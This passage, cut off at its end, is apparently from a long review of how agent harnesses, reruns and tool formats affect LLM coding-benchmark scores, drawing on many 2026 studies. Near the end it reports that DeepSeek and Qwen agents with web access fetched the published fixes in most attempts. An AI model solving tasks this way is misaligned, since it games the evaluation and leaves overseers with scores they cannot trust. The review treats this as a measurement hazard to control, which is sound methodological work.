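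The interaction between model and harness also depends on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues crossed four harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks, from software repair to work that spans several simulated days. They calculated the interaction for how often attempts ended normally with gradable output. For some pairs it was positive on one benchmark and negative on another, so a pair may work unusually well on one kind of task and unusually badly on another.

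There is therefore no general answer to whether the harness matters more than the model, but there can be one for a specific set of models, harnesses and tasks. A company choosing among three leading models and two commercial harnesses could test all six pairs on its own kind of work, and the variances would then describe the choice it faces.

### The Harness Card and the two-by-two test

Papers often omit the details readers need to tell whether two scores come from the same setup. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) uses the term "harness drift" for cases where papers report results on the same benchmark with different harnesses and don't specify which. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a seven-part form that evaluators would publish with every score.

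| Part | What to report | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Tools, schemas, error messages | Task-relevant tools, minimal schemas, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, search for five relevant ones |
| Scheduling | Loop, retries, stopping rule | Three attempts with growing pauses, return to an earlier checkpoint after trouble |
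| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, ten saved checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's output | Self-checking, validation of output, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of allowed tools |

The example is too short to judge tooling parity, because "Task-relevant tools, minimal schemas" doesn't identify the commands the models had. Zhang and colleagues also publish a 25-row specification and say that reproducing the grid takes this level of detail, but even that describes the tools as a "task-relevant tool subset". The seven parts also leave out the model's version and settings.

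Disclosure doesn't measure anything, so Zhang and colleagues add a minimal experiment with two models and two harnesses. The tasks, their order, the grading, the model settings and the stopping rules stay the same. The harnesses must differ in ways that could plausibly affect the results, such as their tool schemas or error handling.

In the grid, moving from H1 to H3 raises GPT-5.4's score by 8.5 points, from 55.0 to 63.5, and GLM-5.1's by 13.0 points, from 52.5 to 65.5. The 4.5-point difference between these gains indicates an interaction between model and harness, and it is large enough that GLM-5.1 overtakes GPT-5.4.

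With only one run of each pair, an evaluator couldn't tell how much of those 4.5 points was luck. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting partial eta squared, which is the interaction divided by the sum of the interaction and the variation between reruns. Calculating it requires at least two runs of each pair. For their full grid it is about 0.92, mainly because the two runs of each pair agree so closely, and it doesn't account for the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the statistic tends to be too high in small grids and doesn't show whether any models changed places, so they want evaluators to report reversals alongside it.

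### Cost, rankings and secrecy

Testing pairs costs more than testing models, since each extra harness means another full run for every model. The total can still be modest. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on 1,800 attempts, and the 18 Harbor-Index runs cost about $2,100, including about $700 for the nine Terminus 2 runs. But Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on their evaluation on 54 benchmarks.

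Connecting benchmarks to agents also used to take more work, because each combination could need its own code. Harbor, the system behind Harbor-Index, needs only one adapter for each benchmark and one connection for each agent. For 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, that means 102 pieces of software instead of up to 1,760.

Interactions between model and harness are hard to measure, so a small grid run on a few tasks to save money may miss them. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four scores, while a gap between two models combines the errors of two. If the errors are independent and equally large, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a gap of the same size.

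Another objection is that a grid doesn't tell people which model is best, but an evaluator can still publish a ranking by first choosing a summary that suits its readers. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, GPT-5.4 comes first only in H1, but it has the highest average and the highest worst-case score. Someone who can't control which harness a model will run in might prefer it for either reason. Someone who is free to use any of the three harnesses should look at the best pair, which is GLM-5.1 in H3. The right summary depends on how much control the user has over the harness, and a single unexplained number would hide that.

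The most serious objection to the Harness Card is that disclosure doesn't make scores comparable. Suppose two cards list different tools, retries and time limits, and one score is 6 points higher. A reader can see from the cards that the gap might not come from the models, but not how much of it each difference caused. Zhang and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that a reader with two cards can locate the source of a gap. Elsewhere they also ask for either one fixed harness for all models or a full grid of models and harnesses. The card is useful mainly because it lets readers reject bad comparisons and helps other researchers run better ones.

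Companies may also refuse to describe their harnesses in full. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a full description would expose design choices they may regard as trade secrets. The paper finds no rule that requires such a description, and suggests that leaderboards could require one for entry and large buyers before a purchase. Even a partial description would help, much as partial lists of software components have helped outsiders audit other programs.

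Evaluators may struggle to say exactly which harness they used, even when they are willing to. Claude Code updated itself during the *MedicalHarness* study, and the paper lists versions 2.1.267 to 2.1.270. Each model had the same version for all its runs, but the version may have differed between models. "Claude Code" could mean any of these versions, so a card for a product like this has to record the version for every run.

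## Does changing the harness move scores more than running the test again?

People who want equal commands, people who want native tools and people who want scores for each pair of model and harness all assume that the harness has a substantial effect. If the effect is small, a shared harness hurts no model much, and a native one helps little. Most studies report only how much a score changes when the harness changes. To tell whether the harness has a substantial effect, an evaluator also needs to know how much the score changes when the same model repeats the same tasks in the same harness.

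### Studies that find large differences

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 offline tasks. In one task, the agent reads a policy document, leaves returned goods out of a sales table, totals the revenue by region, and writes both a data file and a Word memo. The average score across models was 76.2 out of 100 in the NanoBot harness and 52.4 in the OpenClaw harness, a gap of 23.8 points.

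Each model attempted each task only once per harness, but luck can't explain a gap that large. Each harness's average covers 8 × 106 = 848 attempts. A result between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so rerunning everything would typically move the average by no more than 0.5/√848, or 1.7 points. The scoring method is a more likely explanation than luck, but NanoBot still leads by 81.6% to 60.0% on the quality of the finished work alone. Yao and colleagues multiply that quality by a rating of the process, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns after reading the record of the attempt.

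In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and four other harnesses on 350 bug reports and requests from 43 software projects. The best and worst harnesses were 27.4 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and 12.5 points apart with GLM 5.1. These were also single attempts, but chance would typically separate the best and worst of five equally good harnesses by no more than about 6 points on 350 tasks.

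The same study found an even bigger gap without changing the harness. OpenClaw is a general assistant, and SWE-bench's grader accepts only a patch, so Zheng and colleagues needed an adapter to connect the two. Their first, minimal adapter required the model to write the patch as text in its final answer. Their full adapter lets the agent edit the files and then generates the patch from the changes. It also prepares the workspace and removes stray files from the patch. With GLM 5.1 in both cases, switching to the full adapter raised OpenClaw's score from 19.1% to 73.4%. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure the effect of each part separately, but the total effect, 54.3 points, is almost twice the largest gap between harnesses, so a harness can evidently score very badly because of a poor adapter.

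In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the tasks in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code. These rates are consistent with a set of 77 tasks, which would mean 25 passes in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code. Codex may have scored highest partly because OpenAI makes both Codex and the model.

### How much a score moves by itself

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is run again. They collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses, with ten runs of each pair at each of two temperatures. A pair's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a researcher reported.

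The standard deviation of the scores was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises the experiment, the runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. After that, an agent might open a different file, see different code and try a different repair.

If one run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. One time in twenty, then, two runs of the very same agent will differ by more than about 4 points. To detect a true difference of δ points four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

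r = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation of one run. With σ = 1.5, this gives 8.8 runs for a difference of 2 points and 35.3 for a difference of 1 point. Bjarnason and colleagues' own power analysis arrives at about 9 and 36. Halving the difference always quadruples the number of runs.

Many advertised improvements are about this small. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, claims that its own harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model. With this much noise, reliably detecting such a gain would take seven runs of each harness.

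### Seven models, three harnesses and reruns

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han compare how much scores move when the harness changes with how much they move when the same test is run again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of them. mini-SWE-agent sends the model about 800 tokens of instructions and schemas with every step, while Claude Code sends about 16,600.

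The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the agents had no internet access. Liu and Han separated the 45 hardest tasks, which by the benchmark's estimates would take a person more than an hour. The table shows how many of these each pair solved, with reruns after the comma.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
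| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Each harness comes first with two of the models, and two harnesses tie for first with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differ by more than 1.5 points. Reruns are useful because a gap in one run can disappear in the next. In the HY4-Preview row, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

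Liu and Han also counted flips, meaning tasks that an agent passes in one run and fails in another. At the median, rerunning the test flipped 13% of the hard tasks, and so did changing the harness. Changing the model flipped 26%. That last figure depends on which models are compared. The models here range from one that solves 11 tasks to one that solves 37, so swapping two models with similar scores would probably flip fewer tasks.

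Equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability p in one harness and q in another. A rerun flips the result with probability 2p(1−p) in the first harness and 2q(1−q) in the second, while a swap flips it with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). The difference between the swap and the average rerun is

[p(1−q) + q(1−p)] − [p(1−p) + q(1−q)] = (p − q)².

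A harness that turned a tenth of the tasks from certain failures into certain successes would raise the flip rate by 10 points. But a harness that added 10 points to the chance of success on every task would raise it by only 0.1², or 1 point, which is too small to detect with 45 tasks. The flip rates are therefore evidence against each harness having its own set of tasks that it reliably solves, but they provide little evidence about whether one harness is slightly better on all tasks.

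A separate check supports the first conclusion. Liu and Han looked at cases where two harnesses got different results on a task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of 12 cases. When they compared two models this way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases.

### What 45 tasks can show

To find out whether one harness is better overall, an evaluator has to compare the scores themselves, and 45 tasks are too few for that. With a flip rate of 13%, two runs disagree on about 45 × 0.13 ≈ 6 tasks. The other 39 have the same result in both runs and can't help to separate the harnesses. If the harnesses are equally good, each of the six is like a coin toss, and the probability that all six favour the same harness is

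2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

This is the p-value from McNemar's exact test, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A six-to-nil split, a lead of 13 points, is only just significant. A five-to-one split, a lead of 9 points, has a p-value of 0.22. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that no possible difference would be detected four times in five, the usual standard.

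They therefore ran four of the models on the benchmark's remaining 445 usable tasks. A single run of each harness on these tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which have the longest and shortest instructions, differ by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

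Even at this size, a single run can mislead a researcher into reporting a harness effect. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Results were similar on other kinds of work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash edited spreadsheets about equally well in every harness, and the results ruled out differences of more than 2 points. On data analysis, Claude Code ranked first among the harnesses in one run and last in the next.

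### The exceptions

OpenCode did badly with one model, Qwen3.8-27B, trailing Claude Code by 7.9 points and mini-SWE-agent by 9.2 on the larger set. Judging from the logs, the cause was probably OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per response, which this model's reasoning sometimes exceeds. When the limit cut the model off mid-reasoning, OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed, mostly without any change to the code. Claude Code cut the model off in 52 attempts but prompted it to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit.

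Liu and Han's tests of this explanation were inconclusive. They ran 73 tasks that the limit had affected, each twice with the old limit and twice with one four times as high. The model passed 86 of 146 runs with the old limit and 99 with the new one, which isn't quite significant (p = 0.076). On 41 of the tasks, they gave OpenCode Claude Code's instruction to continue, and the pass rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. When they left out every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost a run, the deficits shrank to 3.4 and 4.6 points. The limit may therefore explain about half of the gap, though leaving out tasks on which OpenCode got stuck also makes OpenCode look better.

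Equal commands wouldn't have prevented this. The fault was in the loop, and two harnesses with identical tools can treat a truncated response differently.

With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode was the best harness instead of the worst. It beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs. This gap is the largest of 21 such comparisons, so chance probably inflated it, and the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger task set. Settings can also affect scores. Turning off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but had no detectable effect in the other two harnesses.

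### Taking tools away inside Claude Code

All these comparisons change the whole harness. Liu and Han ran a small side experiment that is more relevant to a dispute about commands. They kept Claude Code, ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks and removed some of the tools.

| Version of Claude Code | Tasks solved (of 45) |
|---|---|
| All tools | 36, 35, 35 |
| No file-editing tools | 36, 37 |
| No shell | 34 |
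| All tools, in a release from a year earlier | 34 |

The model edited files with shell commands when it had no editing tools, as it would in mini-SWE-agent. When it had no shell, it couldn't run the project's tests but still solved 34 tasks. An effect of 10 points could easily go undetected in these runs, and they cover only one very capable model. But nothing in the results suggests that Opus 5 depends on the kind of file editor that Anthropic trains its models to use.

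### Other studies with small differences

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Pi, like OpenCode, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Tasks solved (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
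| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between harnesses is significant, the 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode. Inkling, however, solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode, so luck isn't a plausible explanation for its gap.

Dan and colleagues also split up the variance of the individual results, each of which is either solved or failed. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the pairing of model and harness for 0.4%. They call the remaining 65% task-by-run variation. But each pairing had only one attempt per task, so this remainder also includes any tendency of a harness to suit particular tasks, which only reruns could separate from luck.

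The 0.3% looks smaller than it should because it is a share of the total variance, which includes differences in task difficulty and the luck of each attempt. Zhang and colleagues split up the variance of average scores, and found that the harness accounted for 88% and the model for 3%. The same calculation on the nine scores above gives the harness 9%, the model 80% and the interaction between them 11%. The two studies still disagree sharply, but much less than when 88% is compared with 0.3%.

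*What Does a Harness Buy?* also describes two other studies with similar results. Vats and Golev (2026) tried three commercial-grade harnesses with two models on 50 terminal tasks, once each. The harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues (2026), five harnesses spanned 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models spanned 16.8 points in the same harness. Twelve scores tend to span a wider range than five, however. Most of these scores also come from single runs, as Liu and Han point out, so part of the 4.9 points may be noise.

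### Similar scores at different prices

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the least expensive. Over two runs, Claude Code solved 41 tasks out of 90 and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could be luck. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses' costs were within 8% of each other.

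Liu and Han attribute token use to three things: the instructions and schemas that the harness sends with every step, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. A harness with short instructions can still use many tokens if the model takes more steps, because the history grows with each one. DeepSeek V4 Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though its instructions were the shortest.

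In Dan and colleagues' runs, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. Vats and Golev found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), also cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, followed one harness through 35 consecutive releases. With the model fixed, the harness's score didn't improve significantly, but its token use nearly doubled.

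A tight token budget can turn differences in token use between harnesses into differences in score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved about 83% of the larger set in each of the three harnesses. Liu and Han then rescored the finished attempts, counting as failures those in which the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens. The model's score fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a gap of about 20 points between the highest and lowest. A real cap could have a smaller effect, because an agent that knew about the limit might have used fewer tokens.

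### Why the studies disagree

Variation between runs explains part of the disagreement. If results on *EverydayBench* flip as often as they do on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the gap between two runs of the same agent on 77 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4 points. The 19.5-point gap between Codex and Qwen Code is well beyond that, but the 1.3-point gap between Goose and Pi is too small to distinguish from noise. Comparing only the best and worst of several harnesses widens the gap that noise produces. But noise can't account for the main gaps in *Harness-Bench* and *Claw-SWE-Bench*, so the disagreement must have other causes too.

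One difference is the choice of harnesses. Liu and Han tested established coding agents on coding tasks, while the two studies with the largest gaps mostly tested general assistants, some of which need a lot of help to run on a benchmark at all. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues also ran different kinds of harness, some written for a single benchmark and one generalist. A gap between those two kinds shows how much specialisation helps on that benchmark, but it is a poor guide to the difference between Claude Code and OpenCode, which are both coding products.

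Rankings of these assistants also don't seem to last. Yao and colleagues later tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, and this time OpenClaw did better than NanoBot on all eight types of task for which they give separate averages. The original 23.8-point gap was therefore not a lasting property of the two harnesses. The tasks, the models and probably the harness versions had changed, so nobody can tell which change reversed the order.

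The later test also suggests that the harness's effect depends heavily on the model. For nine of the ten models, the average scores in the seven harnesses had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 3.0 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8, the standard deviation was 14.6 points, and the model scored about 39 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose. Qwen3.8 also had the lowest average score. In the original *Harness-Bench*, too, the models with higher scores varied less between harnesses, and Inkling was the weakest of the three models that Dan and colleagues tested. Perhaps stronger models are better at recovering from an awkward tool or an unhelpful error message.

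But a weak model isn't necessarily sensitive to its harness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the weakest model in Liu and Han's study, yet its scores in the three harnesses were within 5 points of each other on the larger set. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the better models, gained 14 points from OpenCode on the hard tasks.

Some differences between harnesses are small because the tasks were too easy. Kimi K3 solves 97.5% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, so a better harness could add at most 2.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 also has little room to improve on Liu and Han's larger set, where it solves 93 to 95%. Lack of room to improve can't explain Liu and Han's results on the hard tasks, where most models solved about half or fewer.

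Longer work may reveal differences between harnesses that don't show up on single tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, so each request builds on the agent's earlier code. When Cuadron and Gupta moved four models from mini-SWE-agent to three other harnesses, the scores changed by 0 to −29 points. Five of the twelve intervals for these changes were entirely below zero, including all three for GLM-5.3-Flash. Liu and Han's single-task runs had shown no detectable difference between harnesses for that model.

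This could happen because small differences compound over a chain of requests. An agent with a 97% chance of success on each request completes 20 in a row 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), compared with 36% for an agent with a 95% chance (0.95²⁰). A harness effect of 2 points on one request, which a study would need many runs to detect, becomes an 18-point effect on the chain.

For most coding leaderboards, then, the dispute about harnesses probably matters less than any of the three camps supposes. A strong model that leads by 15 points in one established harness will very likely still lead in another, but a 3-point lead, which is common at the top of a leaderboard, may disappear. Evaluators have much better reason to worry about which model got which harness when models are weak, tasks are long or budgets are tight.

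### A test that could settle it

The basic design is a full grid that runs every model in every harness several times on the same tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026) uses this design and doesn't limit the harnesses to two or three commercial products. *Harness-Bench* also uses a full grid, but with only one attempt in each cell. *Identical Runs, Different Results* runs each model-harness pairing 52 times, but on a single task, so its precise results apply only to that task.

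The number of runs follows from the flip rate. If two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks and the disagreement is mostly luck, an evaluator who wants to detect a difference of δ four times in five needs about

r = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (n × δ²)

runs in each harness. With 445 tasks, a flip rate of 14% and a difference of 2 points, this comes to 6.2, so seven runs would do. An interaction of the same size needs about twice as many.

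Running 445 tasks seven times in each of three harnesses takes 9,345 attempts, which is affordable with cheap models. At the prices Liu and Han paid, it would cost about 1,400 yuan with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With Claude Opus 5.5 it would cost about $3,700, even if every task cost as much as the hard ones.

The choice of tasks and models matters as much as the number of runs. The test should include both weak and strong models, and tasks hard enough that the strongest models fail a good share of them. Some tasks should require long chains of steps. The makers of each harness, or people who know it well, should check its adapter before the scored runs, so that no harness loses points because of a faulty adapter. The agents should not have web access. When Liu and Han first ran their DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access, the agents fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude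 agents did so in 4 of 445.

Finally, someone needs to vary the tools while keeping the rest of each harness fixed. Two harnesses can score the same because one has better tools and the other has a better loop, and comparing complete products would not reveal this. A new experiment could follow the one inside Claude Code by comparing a shell-only version of each harness with the full version. It would need several models from different developers and several hundred tasks, since one model on 45 tasks can show only very large effects.

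## Does a shared command set favour some models?

An evaluator can give every model the same commands and still favour some of them, because the commands may resemble the ones those models were trained on. Using the same commands therefore makes a ranking fair only if switching to a different shared set would change every model's score by about the same amount.

### Level, gap and order

Suppose an evaluator replaces command set T1 with T2 for models M1 and M2 and changes nothing else. The level of the scores may rise or fall, which does no harm to the comparison if both move equally. The gap between the models may also change, by

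D = [B(M2,T2) − B(M1,T2)] − [B(M2,T1) − B(M1,T1)].

The order of the models changes only if D has the opposite sign to the old gap and is larger in size. If M1 leads 50 to 46 with T1 and 60 to 58 with T2, the gap has shrunk by 2 points, but M1 still leads. In the earlier example of a file editor that helps M2 more than M1, D is 12 points and M2 overtakes M1. Calculating D requires four scores, so a 10-point gain by one model from a new tool is not evidence of unfairness.

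A shared harness can also completely hide a gap between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable service. The original harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then kept the same three tools but left those decisions to the models, and graded the records against the correct ones. Eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

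### How training can tie a model to its tools

A model calls a tool by writing text. In training, a developer has the model attempt tasks in some harness, then adjusts the model so that the text of successful attempts becomes more likely. That text contains good decisions about the task, but also tool names, field names and a way of writing edits. A new harness describes its own tools in the prompt, and the model has to follow that description even where it conflicts with what it learned in training.

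*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes what may be such a conflict. In the coding harness Pi, the edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with the fields "oldText" and "newText". Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add an invented field, such as "requireUnique", and Pi rejects the call. Older Claude models don't do this. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed this way about 20% of the time, although the replacement text was correct in the calls he inspected.

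Ronacher's explanation for the errors is that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code's edit tool takes a single replacement and one optional setting, and its code silently discards unknown fields. A model that added a stray field in training would still have finished the task and earned its reward. This is a hypothesis, since outsiders can't see how Anthropic trains its models. The errors didn't appear in fresh sessions, and they disappeared when Ronacher turned on the setting that forces calls to match the schema. He didn't measure how many tasks failed because of the errors, and a rejected call may only need a retry.

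Ronacher points out that Claude Code doesn't use the text editor that Anthropic documents for programmers. An evaluator who gives Claude the documented editor in the hope of providing its native tool may be giving it the second most familiar one.

Models also show different habits when they all have the same tools. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks in one harness with 27 tools for documents, images, audio and calculation. On tasks that both models solved, models from the same company used more similar combinations of tools than models from different companies. GPT and Claude models made roughly the same number of calls but differed in how they opened files and in their use of code. This supports the idea that a developer's training leaves a recognisable style. The differences aren't evidence of unfair scores, because the comparison covers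 only tasks that both models solved.

### Models trained in one harness and tested in another

The clearest evidence comes from small open models, because researchers know what went into their training. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four such models, which other teams had built from two base models, on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. It also tested the two base models. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on recorded runs in the OpenHands harness, and the other two on different material. The figures in brackets are the gains over the base model in the same harness.

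| Tasks solved (%) | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
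| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

All three outcomes occur here. Most of the models score lowest in mini-SWE-agent. The gaps between models change by tens of points, and the order changes too. SERA leads the trained models in OpenHands but comes last of the four in Claude Code, while SWE-Lego comes last in OpenCode and first in mini-SWE-agent. With 500 tasks, luck can't explain differences this large.

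Nebius loses 29 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego drops even more in OpenCode, to 8.4%, because OpenCode's parser couldn't read the format of the model's calls. Most attempts therefore contained no usable action, so the score hardly measures programming ability.

Two features of the table weaken the conclusion that training in one harness causes the losses in others. Thangarajah and colleagues took the trained models' OpenHands scores from earlier publications and ran the other three harnesses themselves, so different settings may explain some of the drop. They also argue that the base models vary much less between harnesses, which is true in points, but Qwen3-32B's mini-SWE-agent score is only 28% of its OpenHands score, a smaller share than for any of the three models made from it. Part of the loss may occur because mini-SWE-agent is hard for models of this size.

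The gains from training are more informative. Training improved SWE-Lego's results more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, so gains from training in one harness can carry over fully to another. Nebius, however, kept only about a quarter of its gain when the harness changed. Training on many formats doesn't reliably solve this, since Nex-N1 was trained that way and still gained little in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

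A second experiment in the same paper avoids most of these problems. Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each of which began with a written plan. They tested the model in three harnesses before and after training.

| Tasks solved (%) | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 3.8 |
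| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 1.6 |

The model worked best with OpenCode before training and with Claude Code afterwards. An evaluator comparing the two versions in Claude Code would find a clear improvement, while one using OpenCode might find no change distinguishable from noise.

But the model scored 54.6% in a later release of Claude Code with revised schemas, so it hadn't simply memorised tool descriptions. Thangarajah and colleagues think it learned a style of planning, including how finely to divide the work and when to stop exploring and start editing. If so, an evaluator can't make a shared harness neutral just by choosing familiar tool names.

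### Copying examples or learning from rewards

A model's training may affect how strongly it relies on names. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways on simple tasks that involved looking up places and doing sums. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce recorded solutions. In reinforcement training, it made its own attempts and received a reward for correct answers in the right format. Both versions did very well with the original tools.

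The researchers then changed the tools in several ways:

- They renamed the field that holds a call's parameters from "arguments" to something like "args".
- They added meaningless endings to tool names, or replaced the names with synonyms.
- They replaced the names with random labels such as "Tool_2A3D", so that only the description explained what the tool did.
- They kept a familiar name but rewrote the description to forbid using the tool.

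Both versions handled renamed fields well. With random labels and forbidden tools, the supervised model made many more invalid calls and lost much more accuracy than the reinforcement-trained one. Lv and colleagues conclude that supervised training makes a model rely on names, while reinforcement training makes it use the descriptions.

After 800 training steps, the supervised model lost 50.4 points of accuracy on the forbidden-tool test, compared with 29.8 for the base model. When the researchers mixed altered names and wordings into the training examples, the drop shrank to 14.9 points. When they added altered feedback and unsolvable tasks as well, it shrank to 4.1. A developer can therefore train much of this dependence away. The supervised model's drop on this test was larger after 200 steps, at 67.7 points, which doesn't fit Lv and colleagues' claim that robustness declines as training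 goes on.

The large losses are weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks, because no leaderboard would deliberately give a tool a misleading name. The mild changes are closer to what happens when a model moves from one harness to another. Reinforcement training does not always make a model flexible, and Ronacher blames it for Claude's stray fields, because a forgiving harness rewards sloppy calls.

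In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning while a second AI system kept revising its tools and the automatic reminders it received. Removing these at evaluation lowered the score by up to 7.7 points. Good tools also help models that have never used them before, so at most part of that loss comes from training with those tools. Measuring that part would require subtracting what a model without this training loses when the same tools are removed.

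### Sixteen models and three ways to edit a file

Most comparisons change many parts of the harness at once. Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, changed only the edit tool. He took files from React, a widely used library for building web pages, put a small bug in each and described it in plain English. An agent had to restore the original code. Sixteen models attempted 180 such tasks three times with each of three tools:

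- The patch tool uses the format that OpenAI trains its models to write.
- The replacement tool asks for the exact old text and the new text, like Claude's editor.
- Bölük's own tool, hashline, shows every line with a short tag computed from its contents. The model names the tags of the lines it wants to change and doesn't have to copy the old text.

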